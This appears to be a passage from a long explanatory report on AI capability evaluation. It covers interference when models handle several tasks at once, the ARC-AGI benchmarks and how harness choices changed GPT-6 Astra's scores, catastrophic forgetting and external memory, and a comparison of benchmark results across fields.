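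A model can also compute answers to several tasks in one step. Xiong and colleagues showed this in 2024 with prompts that mixed worked examples of different tasks, such as adding two numbers and giving the answer in different languages, and ended with a new question that fitted all the tasks. The model spread its probabilities for the next token over the correct answers to several of the tasks, which the researchers called task superposition. But once it had picked a token, it usually continued with that task alone, so the user still got one answer.

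Within a single context, a model has to share its output between tasks, either by finishing one before starting the next or by switching back and forth. A parent cooking dinner while helping with homework also switches between tasks, and this counts as concurrency if both tasks make progress during the same period.

The other method is to run separate copies of a model. These copies can share one set of weights, because a data centre can run many conversations together while keeping their contexts apart. They count as separate because nothing in one conversation can affect another unless software passes it along.

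### Several problems in one prompt

Most experiments on combined tasks put several problems into one prompt and compare the results with those for each problem alone. For example, a hypothetical model might solve each of two tasks 90% of the time when given them separately. If its failures are independent and combining the tasks does no harm, it should solve both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A joint rate of 72% would indicate interference.

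A joint success rate below 80% means that at least one task got worse, even if failures on the two tasks aren't independent. If each task fails on 10% of trials, at most 20% of trials can include a failure. But a joint rate of 80% or more doesn't show that neither task got worse. Each task's success rate could fall to 86%, and the joint rate could still be 84% if most of the failures happened on the same trials. It is safer to check each task's own success rate, which should stay at 90% however many tasks share the prompt. Testers also need enough trials, because with only 100 the standard error of an 81% rate is about four points.

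*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured success per question in this way for 34 models on seven benchmarks. It combined up to 12 questions and asked the model to answer them one by one. Every question appeared in every position in the list, so a hard question at the end could not distort the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models on three sets of mathematics problems, first with each question asked alone and then with questions combined. The combined scores are averages over several list lengths.

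| Model | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) | Hard contest problems (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 → 96.2 | 97.0 → 92.1 | 81.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 93.7 → 93.1 | 90.0 → 82.4 | 73.3 → 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 89.2 → 91.3 | 97.2 → 69.9 | 76.7 → 26.6 |

Combining easy problems barely reduced these models' accuracy. On the contest problems, their accuracy fell by between a third and two thirds, even though each prompt held only two to five questions. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports the same kind of decline in 25 models, with smaller drops in the larger ones. *DialogueReason* (2025) also reports it in the model QwQ-32B.

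Pan and colleagues found that letting the models write four times as much made a negligible difference, so the limit on output length doesn't explain the losses. They attribute much of the decline to "overthinking", in which a model writes long, redundant reasoning even for simple problems. One comparison in their results suggests that training can reduce the losses. Two small models each solved 83.4% of the competition problems when given one at a time. When the problems were combined, the model trained to control the length of its reasoning still solved 73%, while the other fell to 42%.

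Those models are now old. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, included Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model released in July 2026, and used a stricter test. They kept only the tasks that a given model had solved alone in three out of three attempts. A model that solves a task 80% of the time would still pass this filter about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so they measured the solo scores again in fresh runs. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of the remaining tasks in one prompt.

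Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when a prompt contained ten graduate-level science questions. On the full set of questions, including ones it didn't always solve, its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.7% when a prompt contained six. A much smaller model fell from 49% to 24% under the same conditions. No model showed such a loss on questions that needed little reasoning, such as ones with a single-word factual answer.

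Li and colleagues trace the losses to the amount of reasoning that each task receives. In the open-weight models, whose reasoning they could divide up by task, the tokens spent on one task shrank roughly as a power of the number of tasks, k:

tokens in combination ÷ tokens alone ≈ k^m

The median value of m was −0.54, with a range of −0.88 to −0.04. At the median, a task in a group of ten gets 10^(−0.54), or about 29%, of the reasoning it would get alone. Every task loses about the same share. Tasks that needed all of their reasoning fail, while those that had received more than they needed still succeed. The same kinds of task failed when the researchers forced the reasoning to stop early.

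The models were therefore hurrying, although they had no time limit and most responses used less than a quarter of the context window. This is a weakness in a system that has to handle a lot of work, but it isn't good evidence that a model can't do two tasks at the same time. Both research teams told the models to answer the questions in order, so the test is more like a written exam than like driving while talking on the phone.

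Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 easy items at once, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. Every model had classified each item correctly when given it alone. Averaged over all list lengths, GPT-5 gave the right total 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%. Success rates declined slightly up to about 100 items, then fell sharply, and every model was below 20% at 2,000.

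This collapse is less dramatic than it looks, because an answer counts as correct only if the total is exactly right. Even with no interference between items, a model that misjudges one item in a thousand would get all 2,000 right only 14% of the time (0.999^2000). Its total would be right slightly more often, since two opposite errors can cancel out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the items compete with one another, though it does show that users shouldn't trust such totals. Chen and colleagues didn't test people, but few would get an exact count from 2,000 reviews in one sitting either.

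### A second task alongside the first

A true dual-task experiment gives the system a second, different task to keep doing while it works on the main one. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five small open models a reasoning problem together with one of three extra tasks: remembering a sequence of three words, counting how often a keyword appears, or doing arithmetic. The numbers are percentages of correct answers to the main problem, averaged over the five models.

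| Main task | Alone | With memory task | With counting | With arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Following a chain of facts | 97.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Analogies | 45.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 38.6 |

A drop of zero to seven points is modest, but the researchers scored only the main problem. A model that ignored the keyword count would still have appeared to do both tasks well. The largest of the five models had 14 billion weights, so the scores are weak evidence about leading systems.

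*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) measures performance on both tasks when a model must obey a formatting rule while answering questions, which resembles remembering to pass on a message at the end of a meeting. Adding the rule lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 6–10%. Models also followed the rule less often when given more work. A Llama model followed it about 82% of the time with one mathematics problem and 70% with five linked ones. A much larger fall for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, is harder to interpret because the first score is for single problems without the rule and the second is for chains of three with it. If all three answers have to be right, chaining alone would lower the score to about 80%. The rule may explain much of the remaining drop, but this comparison can't separate its effect from other effects of chaining.

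*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment on recent models. The main task is to count a row of identical symbols. Claude Sonnet 5 reliably gives the exact number up to about 89 symbols, then fails abruptly. Dai and Fan placed a second task before the row, such as recolouring a grid by a stated rule or following a chain in which each entry names the next. They set its difficulty at 60% of what the model could manage when doing only that task. They also ran controls of the same length that demanded little work, to separate the effect of a second task from that of a longer prompt.

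The controls left the counting limit at 90–103% of its usual value. The chain cut Sonnet 5's limit to 67%, or roughly 60 symbols, in all five repetitions. When Sonnet 5 had to recolour the grid, it counted about as well as in the controls but got the grid right in only 65% of trials. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the grid lowered the counting limit to 81%, which was not reliably worse than the 91% in the matching control. A third task seemed to lower the limit by about 30% in a single run, but the effect disappeared over five runs, so dual-task results from a single run may be unreliable.

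Dai and Fan conclude that the evidence covers one second task per model and can't show whether the tasks draw on a shared resource. That seems right. Interference exists in at least one current model, but it depends on the pair of tasks, as it does in people. Dai and Fan didn't test people on the same pairs. A person with a pencil can count far beyond 89 symbols, but someone counting in their head while remembering the result of another puzzle might not get that far.

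The dual n-back test would allow a direct comparison between models and people, since psychologists have plenty of human data. But the best-known studies of language models use the single version, with one stream of items. Gong and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT got worse as n rose from 1 to 3, and suggested that it had a working-memory limit like a person's. Hu and Lewis tested a range of open models in 2025 and replied that the weaker ones failed at least partly because they misunderstood the task or drifted into a different one. The format is also a problem because a model can look back at earlier letters if they remain in its context window, whereas a person can't. Neither GPT-5's low score for working memory nor the "attention capacity" entry in Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy is a dual-task result.

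### Listening while speaking, and coping with interruptions

Some speech models take in and produce information at the same time. Engineers call them full-duplex, after telephone lines that carry both voices at once. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, represents the user's voice and its own as two parallel streams. Every 80 milliseconds, it receives a slice of the user's speech and generates a slice of its own, which may be silence. It can therefore detect an interruption while it is talking.

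Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time, but both streams belong to one conversation, and people do this without thinking of it as multitasking. A stricter test would have the model read a recipe aloud while counting how often the user says "butter", then compare its scores on both tasks with those of people who do the same. Tests of these models more often measure whether they take turns smoothly and stop when the user interrupts.

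Interruptions are a problem for text models too. In the 2025 study *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu and colleagues changed a problem while models were still reasoning about it, and found that performance could drop by up to 60% when the update came late. The new information in that study belonged to the same task, whereas Gupta and colleagues come closer to interleaved tasks with a condition that mixes the statements of several mathematics problems. Accuracy was 90% with everything in order, 76% with the steps shuffled within each problem, and 55% with the steps of different problems mixed together. Mixing the problems reduced accuracy much more than adding a second task did in the same study. People would also find the mixed statements hard, but no one tested them, so there is no human score to compare with the 55%.

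None of the experiments on combined problems or second tasks described here includes a human group that did the same combination under the same conditions. They can show that interference exists in a model, but not whether it is worse than a person's.

### One agent or thirty thousand

Companies often avoid interference between tasks by giving each task its own copy of the model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If those agents share only their weights, they are separate systems running in parallel rather than one system doing many tasks at once.

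OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, describes how GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model the company released in September 2026, can handle overlapping work. The model can start a tool, such as a slow database search, and work on an independent part of the request while the tool runs. The software later returns the result with the original call's identifier so that the model can match the two. If a user sends a correction in the middle of a job, the software keeps the completed work and includes the correction in a continuation. Both methods keep the work in one context. Astra can also hand parts of a job to subagents, which work in parallel and exchange messages with it, though OpenAI warns developers that it may delegate less often than they want.

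Whether such a group counts as one system depends on what information its members share. In the earlier example of the rescheduled dentist appointment, one subagent might read the email while another keeps the calendar. If the reminder comes on time, the group has done what a single assistant would have done, and the number of contexts involved doesn't matter to the user. If the new time never reaches the calendar, the user in effect has two separate assistants. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test systems whole also applies to coordinated groups, since they say a modern system may include calls to other AI systems. They also point out that the human brain has distinct but connected parts.

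Counting a group of agents as one system makes the human comparison harder. If people in the comparison group should have the same tools as the AI, a coordinator with ten subagents should be compared with a manager with ten assistants, or at least with a person who may use ten copies of a weaker program. Testers could report separate results for a single context and for the whole group. The single-context result would show whether one agent can divide its attention, while the group result is more useful to someone who wants the translation finished and the door watched.

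### What OpenAI demonstrated with Astra

Demonstrations at Astra's launch seem to show that AI can do several things at once. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, VentureBeat, 2026) describes the model creating a 3D game and preparing a legal agreement "while simultaneously handling unrelated requests". *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra offers parallel agent workflows, background computer use* (techAU, 2026) adds that the player dodges asteroids in the game and that the agreement is a licence tailored to particular liability terms.

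People do both tasks for a living, and if the model finished them while answering other requests, it worked on several tasks in the same period. That would show that an AI system can at least attempt this, but not that it did any of the tasks at a human level. A demonstration shows a run that the company chose, and a footnote in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the post's clips as edited excerpts. A viewer can't tell how many runs failed, whether a lawyer would have signed the agreement, or whether one context did everything or several subagents shared the work.

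The launch post also states that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost track of the original request, while Astra answers side questions "without dropping the broader task". This is the ability in question, but the post's score tables, which range from coding to cybersecurity, include no test of simultaneous unrelated tasks. Readers therefore cannot verify the improvement from the post's results.

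A controlled test wouldn't be hard to design. Testers could take 200 pairs of jobs, such as a contract to draft and a small game to build, and have Astra do each job alone, then both one after the other in the same context, and then both during the same period, with unrelated questions arriving at random moments. The back-to-back condition is needed because Li and colleagues found that performance fell when tasks merely shared a prompt. Graders would score every run, including the failures, without knowing which condition it came from, and would also check the answers to the unrelated questions. The testers would record the time taken and fix the number of subagents in advance. For comparison, lawyers who can program, or pairs made up of a lawyer and a programmer, would do the same jobs with the same interruptions.

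## Tests of learning an unfamiliar task and retaining it

Counting, arithmetic and science questions are very common in language models' training data, so the experiments on combined tasks reveal little about how the models handle something new. Other researchers give a system a task it has never seen, measure how quickly it learns, and sometimes test later whether it has retained the skill. By autumn 2026, the best system could learn unfamiliar puzzle games about as efficiently as people do. There is much less evidence that AI systems can retain new skills for weeks.

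### Intelligence as learning efficiency

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system already knew (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test differs from the practice. Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and learn to play a card game equally well, one after five hands and the other after 500. Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

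On this view, a long list of trained skills doesn't show generality. Engineers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or practice, even if it can barely generalise. A company could train one model on a thousand office jobs and find that it can't do the next one. This doesn't make the claim about breadth correct, but it is a good reason to doubt that breadth alone amounts to AGI.

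Some writers think the definition leaves too much out. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests based on the definition may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

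### Three generations of ARC-AGI

The puzzles are the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Chollet published the first in 2019 and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs all three. The puzzles use coloured grids and require no language or cultural knowledge, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that a closed shape has an inside.

In each ARC-AGI-1 task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the first grid contains green outlines, and the rule is to fill every fully enclosed area with yellow and leave outlines with gaps empty. People take about 30 seconds per task on average.

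ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but uses rules with several steps, or symbols whose meaning the solver must work out. A task might show a row of coloured shapes with different numbers of holes above some grey shapes. The solver must notice that the number of holes determines the colour, then recolour the grey shapes to match. The average time rises to about 300 seconds.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with short games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which changes only after the player acts. At each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. In a game labelled cd82, the player controls a container, and a pattern appears in the top left corner of the screen. The player has to discover that one button rotates the container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce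 the pattern. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game requires a player to explore, work out how the game behaves, choose a goal, and plan. The games therefore test the combination reading of the claim. Apart from some easy opening levels, the designers aimed for levels that random play wins less than once in 10,000 attempts. Of the 135 games, 25 are open to the public, and the foundation holds back the rest in two sets of 55. It uses one of these, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models.

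### How the games are scored

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a is the number the system took. With an even number of people, h is the slower of the two middle results. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The maximum of 115% keeps a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula in the paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%.)

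Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a system completes the first k of n levels, its score for the game is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

The first term prevents fast play on some levels from making up for levels the system never finished. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games.

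Because the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to actual actions, a player who completes all six levels of a game in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. A player who completes the first four levels at the baseline pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or 48%. The formula therefore rewards efficient learning far more than finishing, in line with Chollet's definition, but a reader might wrongly take "25%" to mean that the first player solved a quarter of the game.

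Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model loses no points however long it reasons between moves, or if it uses tools to simulate the game in its own code. To limit costs, the foundation stops a run once the model has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, but a level completed at that point would earn only 4% anyway.

### How the scores rose

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on each puzzle's examples. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

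Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. In spring 2025, o3 scored 3% and the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that a version of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at a cost of $1.90 per task, less than the $5 per task that human participants earned. By July 2026, the leading scores were above 90%.

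Some of this progress may come from practice rather than better learning. In a test described in the ARC-AGI-3 paper, the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which match the benchmark's colour codes. The foundation concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train on the solutions that a program confirms as correct. To make this harder, ARC-AGI-3 uses private games that differ from its public ones.

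When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, 0.50%. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the score, so a system would get 0.50% by completing only that level, at the human pace, in about one game in ten.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which also scored below 1%. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without turning it into a rule about the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one button rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another button apply paint. But it never worked out that it should aim the container and then dip it to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

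Models also treated the games as ones they had seen in training. GPT-5.5 played a game about combinations of keys as if it were Breakout. Models sometimes completed a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

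This analysis is limited because AI coding assistants compared the reasoning with written solutions, though people then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a separate run in which it was prompted to explain itself more fully, so it may differ from its reasoning in the scored run.

Models soon began to learn the games. Noqta, a technology blog, reports that scores on the official harness rose from 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

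Before these gains, the paper warned that developers could train models on large numbers of imitation games. ARC Prize's account of Astra doesn't discuss its training, so we can't tell how much such practice contributed. It would matter by Chollet's definition, because the measure should account for experience with similar games. Still, people also have years of experience with games, and a model that transfers its practice to hidden games with new rules has generalised to some extent.

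### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the semi-private games. The difference comes from what the harness lets the model remember.

Before each move, a reasoning model writes out private reasoning, then gives a visible reply that contains its action. The Standard harness carries forward visible notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, this harness replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction, so that the model can build on its earlier work.

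OpenAI had objected to the official harness in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as much text.

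ARC Prize later tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the last row. With reasoning off, Astra did far better in the adapter than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. There should be little private reasoning to preserve in that condition, so compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history probably explains much of the gap. ARC Prize didn't test preserved reasoning and compaction separately.

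The foundation had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that scored 95.3% on the public games after its makers put as much human knowledge into it as they could. Such scores mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

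The adapter is different because its two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, add no information about the games. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on "heavy prompt optimization", but ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't support this for ARC-AGI-3. The people in the comparison group also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The 99.9% therefore seems the fairer figure for a claim about what an AI system can do.

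The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that harness's conditions. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which are results from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

### How well people do

Three statements about human performance on ARC-AGI-3 seem to conflict. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

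The first statement is about the games, not typical players. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public and considered only those that at least two people, usually out of about ten, had solved completely. With ten testers, a game that each person had only a 20% chance of solving would still have about a 62% chance of passing this check (1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9).

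ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each public game. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. Across the 25 games, people fully solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's 48% figure comes from the same public games. It can exceed 42% because people who got stuck still received credit for the levels they had completed.

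The 96% figure comes from a run in the adapter harness and uses a stricter comparison, because the baseline for each level includes only people who completed that level. Astra beat the median of these players on nearly every level and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. OpenAI's launch post quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying this amounts to "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

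So the three statements are compatible. Every game is possible for some people, the average person completes fewer than half of them, and Astra is more efficient than the typical person who succeeds. Even its 62.7% on the Standard harness is above the estimated human average, despite coming from the private games, which are harder for people too. Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the private games, but OpenAI's human estimate covers only the public ones, so it isn't clear whether Opus 5 was below the average person.

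In *momom2's Shortform*, a LessWrong user called the launch comparison of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the scoring sets humans at 100% by using only people who succeeded as the baseline. "P-hacking" seems too strong, since the foundation published its rules and much of its data, but the criticism of the headline is fair. A human average of around 48% would have represented the gap better, and the gap would still have been very large. The same bias now works against AI systems, which makes Astra's result more impressive.

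People saw each frame as a coloured picture, whereas models received it as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on the benchmark. The foundation had already argued in its launch paper that perception wasn't the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 mastered one game in the same text format once it had the right harness. That result shows only that the model could read that game. If perception limited earlier models, their low scores understated how well they could reason.

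Models were also far more expensive than people. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. People received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. Action efficiency is a reasonable measure of how much experience a system needs, but people were still roughly 20 times more cost-efficient.

Astra's result is strong evidence against the combination reading of the claim. The games require several abilities at once, people played them for comparison, and the earlier models failed when one of the abilities was missing. The result holds even if all 135 games are of the same general kind, because one kind is enough to refute this reading.

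### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Before Astra, the foundation argued that as long as a gap remained between people and AI on its tests, "we do not have AGI". Now that the gap on ARC-AGI-3 has closed, the foundation says this doesn't prove that Astra is AGI. The two positions are consistent, though critics might suspect the foundation of changing its standard. Under its definition, the ability to learn one kind of game that people can learn is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

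The foundation cautions that the games have a narrow format and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each game also has a fixed goal and an end. A new employee, by contrast, may have to deal with colleagues who change their minds, and may never learn whether a decision was right. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

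ARC Prize's games also did not test retention across sessions. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, and neither people nor models had to return a week later to play a new level of the same game from memory. ARC Prize has described carrying lessons from one level to the next as "continual learning", but that term usually means keeping new knowledge across sessions.

### Where a system can keep what it learns

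If an office changes its filing rules on Friday, an AI assistant could still have access to the new rules on Monday in one of three ways.

If the conversation from Friday is still in its context window, the assistant can continue. The model's weights don't change, so the new knowledge disappears when the conversation closes. OpenAI's gains from retained reasoning and compaction also depend on keeping information in the context window. Compaction keeps the knowledge available for longer by summarizing the conversation, but the summary can omit a detail that later matters.

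The assistant could also save the rules in a file or database outside the model, and software could put them back in the context window on Monday. Again, the weights stay the same. This works only if the assistant saved the right information and the software retrieves it when it is needed.

Lastly, engineers could train the model further on the new rules. The weights would then store the rules, so the assistant wouldn't have to look them up. But further training can damage what the model learned earlier.

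### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks, and ordinary training changes those weights to fit only the new examples.

A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how training on a new example can undo what was learned from an old one. For the inputs x₁ and x₂, the model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. Training it next to output 3 for the input (1, 0) changes only w₁, from 1 to 3, because the second input is zero and w₂ has no effect on the error. The model now correctly outputs 3 for (1, 0), but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

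The toy model could have fit both examples with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and training on the two together would have found these weights. Engineers therefore often mix old examples with new ones, but this takes more computation and requires having kept suitable examples of everything the model should remember.

Language models can forget much of what they knew when they learn something new. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The researchers' own method stores knowledge in a large bank of memory slots and updates only the slots that matter most for the new facts. With this method, the model learned the new facts equally well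 and its score fell by 11%.

That is a big improvement, but an 11% loss would be serious if it happened every time a model learned something. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, another 2025 study, by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, tested whether a model could write its own training material. The model read a passage, wrote facts that followed from it, and trained on them. With the passage removed, it then answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 32.7% with no training. When it learned passages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined.

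These experiments used small models and tested factual recall, so they don't establish what a leading company could achieve with a large one. But the results show why assistants don't normally retrain themselves every night. The company would have to check after each update that nothing else had been damaged, and do so separately for each customer whose assistant had learned different things.

### Whether external memory is enough

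External memory avoids catastrophic forgetting because the weights don't change, and it can be very effective. *ARC AGI Arcade*, from the agent software company Agno, reports that Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on public ARC-AGI-3 games without notes and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6. With the notes, it also produced a third as many tokens. Agno argues that companies could have their best model solve hard cases and write notes on the lessons for cheaper models to use. People can read and correct such notes, which they can't easily do with weights.

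The result comes from the vendor, and good notes leave the model with much less to discover for itself, which is what the games are meant to test. The result therefore shows that a model can apply lessons from outside its weights, which is close to what the office assistant needs to do, but it doesn't show that the model could have learned those lessons itself.

A model with memory won't necessarily use it well. OpenClaw, a harness with memory and tools for running code, scored only 5.2% on the public games on the community leaderboard in May 2026. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 played almost perfectly with a log of past moves that it could search and analyse using its own programs. The two tests differed in too many ways to show whether the model or the harness caused the gap in scores.

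A system can also save a mistake. If Opus 4.7 had written down its false theory about teleporting, a later session would have started with the same error. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a memory meant to reduce this risk. It rates each entry from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly.

Some people doubt that notes are enough, because some skills are hard to put into words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in 2025 with the example of a saxophone lesson in which each student gets only one attempt. The teacher then sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never held the instrument. No student would learn to play well, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks current models are in much the same position when they start each session with only a written record of the last.

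The comparison is a little unfair to AI models, because they start with far more relevant skill than a student who has never touched a saxophone. A model that already knows how to file documents needs only the new rules, which a page of notes can supply. Patel's argument is stronger for judgement that people develop through many small corrections, such as an editor's sense of what a particular writer will accept. If notes can't capture that judgement, the system would need some way to learn from practice and retain what it learned.

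External notes would probably raise a current system's memory storage score above the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. But no ARC-AGI-3 result shows a system building up a skill over weeks of work, as a person does in a new job.

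## One model's results across many benchmarks

The ARC-AGI-3 games show how well GPT-6 Astra learns one kind of task. Testing breadth requires giving the same system many different tasks. Astra has scores on more than 30 benchmarks. It did better than the human comparison group on at least two very different ones, the games and a set of science questions, but most of its other scores have no human result for comparison.

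### GPT-6 Astra in six fields

The table gives six of the scores in OpenAI's launch post, next to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | What the system must do | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6 | 73.2 | None reported |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96.0 | 93.7 | 69.7 |
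| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer (partial credit) | 72.6 | 70.2 | None reported |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete coding jobs by typing commands | 57.9 | 52.6 | None reported |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from many fields | 57.2 | 63.6 | None reported |
| AutomationBench | Automate office workflows with several steps | 41.4 | 26.9 | None reported |

OpenAI says it ran the evaluations of its own models and reported the best score at any level of reasoning effort. OSWorld's developers produced the computer-use score for Opus 5. The software company Vellum points to a note from Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. That is a good reason for an outside check of the mathematics score, but it isn't evidence that Astra was trained on the problems.

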